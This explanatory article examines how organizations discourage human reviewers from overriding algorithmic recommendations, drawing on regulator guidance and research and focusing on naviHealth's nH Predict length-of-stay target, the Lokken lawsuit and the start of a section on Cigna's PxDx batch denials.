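# Organizations that penalize human reviewers for overriding an algorithm

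## How human review of an algorithm works, and how an override gets penalized

Many organizations use an algorithm to recommend decisions about individual people and employ a human reviewer to check each recommendation before it takes effect. A recommendation may be a score, a date, a label or an action. An override is a decision by the reviewer that goes against the recommendation. These checks only work if the reviewer can disagree, but some organizations penalize reviewers who do. A reviewer who overrides may miss a performance target, lose time to paperwork, need a superior's signature or face discipline. An override penalty is any burden or harm that falls on a reviewer because of an override. Workers, researchers and plaintiffs in lawsuits have described or alleged such penalties in nursing home coverage, health insurance claims, content moderation, child welfare and hospital care.

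In an invented example, a social worker at a county benefits office decides how many hours of home care disabled applicants receive. The software recommends 14 hours a week for a man in his seventies. The social worker has visited him and thinks he needs about 25, because the daughter who used to stay with him at night moved away in the spring, and the county's records still list her at his address. To enter 25, the social worker has to fill in a justification form, which takes about twenty minutes, and wait for her supervisor to sign it. The office also wants its staff to match the software in 95% of cases, and she is at 94% this month. Accepting the 14 hours takes one click, and if the man later falls at night, nobody at the office will connect the fall with her decision.

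### The steps of a review

The reviewer usually sees the algorithm's recommendation before forming her own opinion. The recommendation may also be the default, meaning it takes effect unless someone changes it.

She then gathers information. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take additional factors into account. This guidance has been under review since a new data law passed in 2025. The ICO doubts that a review is meaningful if the reviewer can see only what the algorithm saw. Notation from *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, helps to show why. The algorithm's prediction is f(X), where X stands for the recorded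 facts of the case, and the human prediction is g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant facts that the algorithm can't access, such as the daughter's move, and these are the main reason to hope that human review helps. ε stands for noise, such as the effect of the reviewer's tiredness or an applicant's manner, and is the main reason people distrust human review.

Next the reviewer accepts or overrides the recommendation, and the organization logs the decision. In the *Human review* section of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organizations to log every override and the reasons for it. Its guidance also calls for an analysis of how often, and why, reviewers accepted and rejected recommendations. If an organization requires reasons only for overrides, agreeing with the algorithm takes less work than overriding it, even before anyone sets a target.

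Finally, sometimes months later, someone assesses the reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, suggests in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that organizations track error detection and override frequency to judge whether oversight works. Override frequency is close to the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers override. The ICO treats routine agreement as a warning, because the law may treat decisions as fully automated if reviewers cannot show that they assessed the cases. But an employer can use the same log to fault an employee for a high override rate.

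### Why organizations keep the reviewer and discourage the override

The most obvious reason to keep a person in the process is the law. EU data protection rules, for example, restrict significant decisions that a machine makes alone. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), University of Michigan researcher Ben Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that mandate or recommend human oversight of government algorithms.

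Organizations also hope that reviewers will catch mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles a person can play, including correcting errors, bias and a poor fit with the situation, and less obvious ones such as preserving the dignity of the people concerned. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found evidence that reviewers can correct errors. They studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Somebody also has to answer for the outcome, and an applicant who contests a decision needs to reach a person with the authority to change it.

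Organizations also have respectable reasons to discourage overrides, one of which is consistency. An office that lets every social worker depart from the software at will is likely to give similar people different amounts of care. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges even where courts assigned the cases at random. Green draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea that frontline public servants face a paradox, because they must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person, and each aim interferes with the other.

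Overrides also cost money. If an organization bought an algorithm to save staff time, each override uses up some of the time saved, and in benefits or insurance an override may mean paying for something the algorithm would have denied.

Some organizations also distrust individual judgment, and the best evidence supporting that distrust comes from American bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Another study of bail, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, found that judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk.

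In one setting, the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American risk score, were wrong more often than the decisions judges made without it. The first randomized field trial of the score found no significant difference in errors between judges who saw it and those who did not, although judges who saw it followed it 70% of the time.

An employer could reasonably conclude from this evidence that most people should override less. The evidence gives weaker support for penalizing every override, because that would also penalize the 10% of reviewers who override well. A small deterrent might still help if it stopped careless overrides but not the ones a reviewer feels sure of. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the mechanisms that researchers have yet to evaluate.

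### The pressures on a reviewer

Seven kinds of pressure recur. They differ in what triggers the cost.

| Pressure | How it works | When the reviewer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence target | Management sets a goal for how closely decisions match the recommendations | Each override moves the reviewer away from the goal |
| Score for agreement | A rating counts a match with the recommendation as a correct answer | An override lowers the rating, even if the reviewer was right |
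| Sign-off by a superior | An override takes effect only once a supervisor approves it | On every override, in delay and in having to argue upward |
| Written justification | The reviewer must give reasons for an override and none for an acceptance | On every override, in time |
| Discipline | Management warns or dismisses staff over their overrides | After overrides that management dislikes |
| Legal liability | The reviewer is more exposed to blame after an override than after an acceptance | Only if the override turns out badly |
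| Productivity quota | Management requires a number of cases per hour or shift, or limits the time per case | On any slow case, whichever way the decision goes |

Reviewers can face penalties for overriding an algorithm even when they have formal authority to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers had the right to change the category. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. It also notes that even when nobody forbids an override, a reviewer may hold back for fear of what could follow if the recommendation later turns out to have been correct.

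A productivity quota can keep a reviewer from forming a view at all, whereas the other pressures in the table penalize disagreement and so affect reviewers who already have a view. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. An employee in that position may never learn that a particular notice is wrong.

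The remedies differ accordingly. The social worker in the invented case knows what she thinks but dreads entering it, so more time would do little for her. A colleague who has forty seconds per file needs more time, and a promise of no reprisals would do little to help. Regulators address the two problems separately. In its checklist, the EDPS asks that operators be able to halt a system without risk of reprisal and, in another item, that they have a maximum workload per shift. The ICO wants reviewers to be confident that they "will not be penalised" for an override, and it also calls for a manageable caseload in its audit toolkit.

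The two kinds of pressure compound each other. Suppose the social worker also has to close three cases an hour. On a slack day, the twenty-minute override form is only a nuisance, but under this quota it takes up the time for a whole case, so the quota penalizes overrides too.

### Automation bias

People also accept wrong recommendations when they would lose nothing by refusing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It produces omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, where a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it. In one experiment cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced readers and novices.

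Researchers can isolate the effect by recording a person's judgment before and after the advice appears. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with computer assistance, describes the usual measure, which is how often someone who was right at first switches to the system's wrong answer. This measure would not count the social worker, because she still believes the man needs 25 hours when she clicks on 14.

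The boundary is less clear in the field, and even in some experiments. Under the heading of automation bias, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions on an annotation task. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held a favorable view of AI. The second result fits the definition of automation bias well. The first looks more like the twenty-minute form, because the extra effort falls on the person who disagrees and a designer could remove it.

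In bail decisions too, a judge's wish to avoid blame can look like misplaced trust in an algorithm. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and none in others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge, who could share the blame for it. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

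The extent of automation bias is unsettled. Green cites research in which it persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output, though asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can help. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed findings on whether time pressure makes the bias worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of over-reliance among judges, who override often and in one long-running program came to follow the algorithm less over time. This may be partly because judges have no line manager with an adherence target.

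### The worry about oversight on paper

If a reviewer cannot realistically disagree, her signature may still serve the organization by making a person answerable for a bad outcome. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, gave this worry its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which deforms in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers, because the nearest person gets the blame and may have had little control over what happened.

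Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them into shutting off pumps that the safety system had correctly started. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* was attributing it mainly to human error.

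The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a second case, and it shows how certification rules can formalize the problem. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, officially only the pilot can have failed.

The concept only partly applies to desk work, because Elish was writing about sudden, public accidents and the press coverage of them. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The harm came to light slowly, investigators had time to trace it to software, and the manufacturer took the blame. A wrong benefits decision also tends to come to light slowly, if at all. The mismatch between control and responsibility does carry over to desk work. The social worker who clicks on 14 hours is treated as the person who chose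 that number, and the 95% target is not recorded in the man's file.

Green turned from accidents to policy and examined 41 documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven insist that human input be "meaningful". He finds two flaws in these policies. First, people are mostly bad at overseeing algorithms. They defer to wrong recommendations, reject right ones, and often bring in their own biases. Second, the policies reassure the public anyway, so agencies can adopt poor algorithms and leave frontline staff to take the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. He had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green proposes that before agencies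 adopt an algorithm, they prove that their staff can oversee it and then submit the plan to public review.

Green's evidence suggests that freeing reviewers to override would not be enough, because many of their overrides would be mistakes. But this evidence mainly concerns reviewers' ability. Green treats the first condition of meaningful oversight, that people be allowed to override, as already met in most high-stakes settings. The written rules do allow it, but he doesn't address the consequences for the person who overrides, which are what held back the Polish advisers.

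More recent work puts more emphasis on the negative consequences of an override. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, distinguishes ceremonial from substantive review and holds that substantive review depends partly on an institution's willingness to accept those consequences. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" to describe arrangements that maintain the appearance of control, and recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, authority and organizational protection to judge independently.

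Regulators have begun to find such arrangements in ordinary offices. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes employers whose software grades job applicants by color. A hiring manager considers the scores, profiles and answers of the candidates who do well, but simply clicks to reject those the software marks red. The ICO counts those rejections as fully automated decisions.

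## naviHealth: a target to stay within 1% of the predicted nursing home stay

In 2023 naviHealth, a company that manages nursing home stays for American health insurers, gave its staff a target based on software called nH Predict, which estimated how many days each patient would stay. The combined stays of an employee's patients were to be no more than 1% longer than the software estimated. Former employees say they could lose their jobs for missing the target. UnitedHealth Group, which owns naviHealth, says the software does not decide anyone's coverage. A lawsuit over whether it does is before a federal court in Minnesota.

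### Medicare Advantage and post-acute care

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and older. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and nursing homes directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member, and the insurer pays for the care, so the insurer gains when members use less care. The insurer must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers, but it may require prior authorization, which means that a doctor or facility needs its approval before care begins. By 2023, more than 30 million people, a majority of those eligible, were in Medicare Advantage plans, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

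Post-acute care is the care people need after they leave a hospital. Someone recovering from a stroke or a broken hip might go to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Sicker patients may need a rehabilitation hospital or a long-term acute care hospital, and others can manage at home with visits from a nurse. In 2022, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare an average of about $14,650, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home visits.

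Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing facility after a three-day hospital stay, as long as the patient needs skilled care every day and can't practically get it elsewhere. Care that keeps the patient's condition stable counts, even if the patient isn't improving.

An insurer can have good reasons to shorten these stays. Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated naviHealth for the health news outlet STAT, explain that for decades some nursing homes kept patients as long as they could and billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most patients would also rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush, founded naviHealth to cut this waste. UnitedHealth bought the company in May 2020 for $2.5 billion. By 2023 naviHealth also worked for Humana and many regional insurers, and the plans it served,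 including UnitedHealth's, covered more than 15 million people.

### What nH Predict produces

An employee enters the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation, and answers questions about how well the patient can do daily tasks, such as eating with a spoon or getting to the toilet. The software then looks for similar patients in a database of about six million. Its report estimates the length of the stay, the amount of therapy, the likely physical gains, the risk of a return to hospital and the help the patient will need after leaving.

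The length of stay in this report is estimated from how long similar people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that past stays also depended on family support, how accessible people's homes were and what they could afford. If many patients in the database went home on day 15 because they had run out of money, the software will predict short stays for people like them. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni pointed out that the estimate is an average, so patients who are sicker than average will tend to need longer. Nobody can know at admission who will develop pneumonia in the second week.

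naviHealth has published no study of the tool's accuracy. Even so, several former employees found it useful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs, and said that their objection was to how the company applied it.

### Who may approve and who may deny

The most detailed official account of the process is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in February with sworn declarations from the company's managers. Of the roughly 2,000 nurses and therapists who do the everyday work, about 460 handle requests for admission and 1,500 are care coordinators who follow patients already in a facility. They may approve care but may not deny it. A coordinator who cannot determine that a patient still meets Medicare's criteria refers the case to one of naviHealth's approximately 122 medical directors. Only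 these physicians may issue a denial.

nH Predict comes in earlier. It helps the coordinator plan for the patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment in good time. It also helps her set the dates on which she will collect the patient's records and either authorize a longer stay or refer the case. UnitedHealth says that the final choice of dates rests on her clinical judgment.

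Two of the company's managers have sworn that physicians make the denials, and one of them adds that naviHealth does not use nH Predict or its reports to deny care. New medical directors spend eight to twelve weeks in training, part of it on Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce documents showing that the directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they deny. If all this is accurate, a coordinator who trusted the software too much still couldn't end anyone's coverage, because a doctor would have to examine the case and agree.

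The estimate could still affect who gets a denial by influencing when coordinators review cases. Suppose a patient recovering from hip surgery will be able to climb her stairs at home on day 24. If the coordinator reviews her case that day, she goes home without a denial. If the review happens on day 17 because that is the software's predicted discharge date, the coordinator has to approve another week or refer the case to a medical director, who may conclude in good faith that she no longer needs daily skilled care.

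The coordinator can't deny coverage, but she can decline to approve it, and according to UnitedHealth, a medical director considers a denial only after she declines. When she approves days past the predicted date, she is in effect overriding the algorithm, even though UnitedHealth does not call the estimate a recommendation. If her employer scores her on how many days her patients stay beyond their estimates, each such approval counts against her. The rule that only physicians may deny coverage protects a patient from a coordinator who approves too little only if the physician then judges the case afresh.

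At least one medical director appears to have relied on the estimate. In 2019 nH Predict predicted a nursing home stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, although she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified. More than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's decision speculative at best and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care. This happened before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and her insurer was a different company, Security Health Plan, so the case is weak evidence about later practice.

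On admissions, a memorandum by UnitedHealth Group's lawyers states that medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny a prior authorization request. The lawyers cite a paragraph from a declaration by naviHealth vice president Allysia Druga. In it, she says that naviHealth's procedure, going back to 2019, had staff run an nH Predict report when they referred a request for nursing facility care to a medical director, and that naviHealth ended the practice in May 2023. She does not say there that medical directors never relied on the tool to deny requests. The physicians may have ignored the reports. But two employees had told Ross and Herman in 2023 that naviHealth used the tool on admission requests until that summer, and Druga's declaration at least partly supports their account.

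### The target and the people who worked under it

Ross and Herman obtained a document with one coordinator's performance goals for 2023. One goal was to keep her patients' stays within "<1% overall" of the predicted length. Her goal for 2022 had been less than 3%. A presentation to a larger group of employees showed their monthly results against the 1% target, along with their number of patients per day and the share of patients they had spoken to in person.

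Another internal document, which naviHealth updated soon after the 2020 takeover, gave coordinators arguments to use with nursing homes that resisted a discharge. If a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave, the coordinator was to explain that the projection was based on similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth's spokesperson said the purpose was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. A good reviewer might ask that question, but she would need to be free to accept the answer.

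These documents establish that the target existed, but the evidence about its consequences comes from three former coordinators, all licensed therapists, who spoke to the reporters, two of them anonymously. They said that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. The third, occupational therapist Amber Lynch, lost her job in the spring of 2023. She said that naviHealth fired her for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late, which she blamed on her caseload. Overrides alone therefore can't explain her dismissal. Another coordinator had 27 patients when interviewed and had had 40 in one recent week. Caseloads that large also put coordinators under the kind of time pressure that a productivity quota creates.

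Staff had complained earlier that their superiors blocked exceptions. In 2021, employees in at least two states noticed that seriously ill patients were losing coverage even though coordinators had clearly marked them as not ready to leave. In internal messages, they discussed two patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. One supervisor told them the physician who kept overruling them "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." Former employees said managers resisted attempts to extend a stay past the predicted date and asked whether people who kept trying needed retraining. A senior clinical manager at naviHealth said the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read the whole file. An attorney at the Medicare Rights Center said it was hard to tell whether the denials were unlawful without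 all the details.

Lynch and the others said that most of their requests for more days were denied. Being overruled by a physician is not in itself a penalty, but a coordinator who expects a denial has little reason to risk her standing by asking. Their account is hard to reconcile with UnitedHealth's, in which a coordinator can approve a longer stay herself. The filing may describe an authority that coordinators formally had but felt unable to use, or the procedure may have changed by 2026.

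UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. naviHealth's spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. If a coordinator missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look into the reasons, but they would not apply the target to an individual patient or judge an employee on it alone. This arrangement is milder than the one the former coordinators described, but it would still penalize overrides if missing the target lowered a coordinator's overall rating or made her explain herself to a supervisor.

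### How much room 1% leaves

nH Predict gave Walter a predicted stay of 16.6 days. One percent of that is 0.166 days, or about four hours, so a stay of 17 full days would be 2.4% over the prediction.

The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, however. The coordinator met it if their total days in the nursing home came to less than 101% of the total predicted. For 27 patients, each predicted to stay 16.6 days, the predicted total would be 448 days, and the 2023 target would allow about four and a half extra days for the whole group. The 2022 target of 3% would have allowed about 13. A single patient who needed five more days because of an infection would use up the entire 2023 allowance. Covering three extra weeks for someone like Walter would take the combined allowance of 127 patients with 16.6-day predictions.

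When patients left early, the coordinator could allow others longer stays and still meet the target. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. A patient who went back to hospital on day 3 would free up more than 13 days for the others. The newer target may therefore have been less strict than it sounds, although some of the extra days came from patients whose condition had worsened.

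Chance alone would also make many coordinators exceed the target. Suppose that the software is right on average and that individual stays vary around its estimates with a standard deviation of 8 days, a figure invented for illustration. The average stay of 27 patients would have a standard error of 8/√27, or about 1.5 days, which is 9% of the predicted stay. A coordinator who gave every patient exactly the right number of days would miss the 1% target about 46% of the time. With 300 patients, she would still miss it about 36% of the time. She could meet it reliably only by steering some patients' stays toward the prediction.

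Across 100,000 patients, the standard error would shrink to about 0.15% of the predicted stay, so management could learn something from a 1% deviation. This fits the spokesperson's description of a measure based on company-wide data. But the 2023 document listed the target among one employee's own goals, and Lynch said her managers held her to it personally.

### Denial rates after naviHealth took over

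Senate staff obtained figures from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business) and its two largest competitors in Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all requests for post-acute facilities rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calls this an increase of 172%, but the two rates give an increase of 161%. Over the same period, the company's denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. The denial rate rose most steeply for skilled nursing facilities, from 1.4% to 12.6%, and annual denials for them grew from roughly 3,000 to 34,000.

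| Year | UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospitals | UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | Humana, skilled nursing | CVS, skilled nursing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 4.5% | 19.0% |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

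These figures are weak evidence that nH Predict or the adherence target caused the ninefold rise over three years. They cover requests for admission that UnitedHealthcare initially denied, whereas the target concerned how long patients stayed once admitted. The 1% version of the target also dates from 2023, after the last year in the table.

The comparisons in the table don't suggest that the software was the explanation either. Denials also rose at rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. Humana had been a naviHealth client since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate started unusually low and ended well below CVS's. UnitedHealthcare evidently changed something, but the change seems to have been broader than one tool.

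The date of the handover is also disputed. The subcommittee's staff put it in 2021, based on an internal agenda, and treated 2022 as naviHealth's first full year. Druga swore that naviHealth began providing certain post-acute services for UnitedHealthcare on or around July 1, 2019. If the staff's date is right, the denial rate for skilled nursing had nearly tripled before naviHealth took over, but if Druga's is right, almost all of the rise came afterward.

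UnitedHealthcare was also automating other parts of prior authorization. Minutes from April 2021 record that tests of a different model had led to more denials, which the company attributed to evidence that reviewers had previously missed. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 is more relevant to nH Predict. Its notes describe a coordinator completing the tool's assessment to determine the best place for a patient after hospital. UnitedHealth told the Senate staff that the document is wrong if it suggests that the tool decided admissions. The Senate report is not an independent source on the pressure to follow the algorithm, because the staff cite Ross and Herman's reporting for it.

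A better test would compare how many stays ended in a denial, and how many of those denials fell within a day or two of the predicted date, before and after naviHealth tightened the target. The Senate figures don't include these counts.

### The "90% error rate"

The 90% figure in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is the share of challenged denials that patients eventually got reversed, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients ever appealed. News stories and social media posts often claim instead that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time.

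Suppose that naviHealth denies 100,000 patients. At those rates 200 appeal and 180 win. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800 denials. If a is the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of appeals they win and q the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, the overall error rate is

e = a × r + (1 − a) × q

With a = 0.002 and r = 0.9, the first term is 0.0018, so the overall rate depends almost entirely on q. The appeals show that at least 0.18% of the denials were wrong, but the overall rate could be almost anything above that.

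People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make q lower than 90%. But people also decide not to appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home while she still needed a mechanical lift to be moved. Her daughter told Ross and Herman that she made about 100 phone calls to find out why the payments had stopped and where her mother could go. They lost the first two appeals before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full. A patient without that help might have given up despite having an equally good case. The two lost appeals also show that an appeal can fail even when the denial was wrong.

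The 0.2% figure is doubtful for nursing home stays. In 2023 a naviHealth supervisor showed staff that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to patients' stays in the first several months of the year. If each appeal added about four days, 20,000 days would mean 5,000 appeals. At an appeal rate of 0.2%, 5,000 appeals would mean 2.5 million denials in a few months. UnitedHealthcare and Humana together received only about 340,000 requests for skilled nursing admission in all of 2022. Either the appeal rate for these stays was far higher than 0.2%, or the figure applies to a different group of patients.

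The same pattern appears less starkly across Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter reports that in 2023 patients appealed about 12% of prior authorization denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. That success rate is a good reason to suspect that many unappealed denials were wrong too, but finding out how many would require a new review of a sample of them.

The 90% also measures errors in denials, not errors in the software's predictions. A physician could wrongly deny a patient whose stay nH Predict had estimated correctly, or rightly approve one whose stay it had badly underestimated. Some patients appear in the count more than once, because a successful appeal does not settle how long the stay will last. One former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. She said another denial nearly always followed.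 The spokesperson said a new denial may come because an obstacle to going home, such as a missing wheelchair ramp, has since been resolved, or because naviHealth disagrees with the outside contractor that decided the appeal.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 and want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict. Humana faces a class action on nearly identical facts, and Cigna is defending a suit over a different system.

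On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, rest on the plan documents, in which UnitedHealthcare told members that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make the decisions about their care. Tunheim later confirmed that the plaintiffs can sue only over breaches of those documents. The court therefore has to decide whether the people named in the documents made the decisions, not whether Lokken was medically entitled to a longer stay.

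UnitedHealth reads the remaining question narrowly, as whether nH Predict replaced physicians. It resisted handing over coordinators' performance metrics by arguing that coordinators never issue denials, so an adherence target for them is irrelevant. The plaintiffs asked for evaluation, pay and discipline records that covered coordinators as well. The contract's wording partly supports them, because it says that clinical staff, as well as physicians, decide according to the appropriateness of care. A coordinator who withheld an approval to protect her metrics would not be deciding on that basis.

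In its *Order* (2026), dated March 9, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota largely sided with the plaintiffs on these records. UnitedHealth must produce documents going back to November 2017 on the performance evaluation, compensation and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. The court called the coordinators' records directly relevant. It refused a broader demand for the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee and did not require UnitedHealth to hand over nH Predict's source code or data. It left the question of whether the tool decides coverage for later in the case.

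The starting date lets the plaintiffs compare how naviHealth treated its staff before and after UnitedHealthcare became a client in 2019, and before and after the takeover in 2020. If the goals tightened and naviHealth disciplined staff who missed them, the records could confirm what the former coordinators told the press. They could also show that supervisors rarely acted on the target, as UnitedHealth's description of it suggests.

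The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on May 21, gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification and the parties until March 11, 2027 to finish gathering facts. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

Even then, the personnel files may reveal less than the plaintiffs hope. Julie Karger, a senior director in UnitedHealth Group's personnel department, says in another declaration filed by the company that the files generally leave out managers' notes and informal reprimands. When someone loses a job, the file usually contains a short code, such as "involuntary", and no further explanation.

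## Cigna: doctors signing batches of denials

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, has used software called PxDx to pick out bills for care it considers medically unnecessary, and its doctors then sign the denials. In March 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. Cigna disputes the figure, and a lawsuit over PxDx is before a federal court in California. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, has said that managers pressed her to work faster on a different kind of case, which doctors review one at a time.

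### How PxDx works

PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". After a patient has a test or treatment, the clinic sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. The software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for that procedure. A vitamin D test, for example, has more than 200 acceptable diagnosis codes. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes into a batch for denial, which a Cigna medical director signs electronically. The patient gets a letter, and the clinic can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code or appeal.

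Cigna needs the signature because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. Ordinarily a nurse screens the claim and then a medical director examines it, a process that former executives said can cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, paying the claim cost Cigna less than reviewing it. Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, in 2010 to find savings, and he led the team that created the list. He told the reporters that the list let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. He said Cigna would need many more doctors if they had to review each denial by hand.

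Cigna was paying every claim for autonomic nervous system testing, which can detect nerve damage from diabetes, without looking at the patient's file. In a 2014 presentation, the company said it expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million by adding the test to the PxDx list, which it then did. The expected saving was about $135 per denied claim. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have exceeded that, so these denials made financial sense only if doctors spent very little time on them.

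Accounts differ on what the doctor sees before signing. Former employees said that medical directors saw no patient records, and two former Cigna doctors said that the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender. Cigna's lawyers described a fuller review in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. They said that the medical director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, but they didn't mention the patient's medical record. If that is all the doctor sees, she has little more information than the software had, and the ICO doubts that such a review is meaningful.

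Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test in the fall of 2021 confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, even though documenting one would have required a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

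### 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

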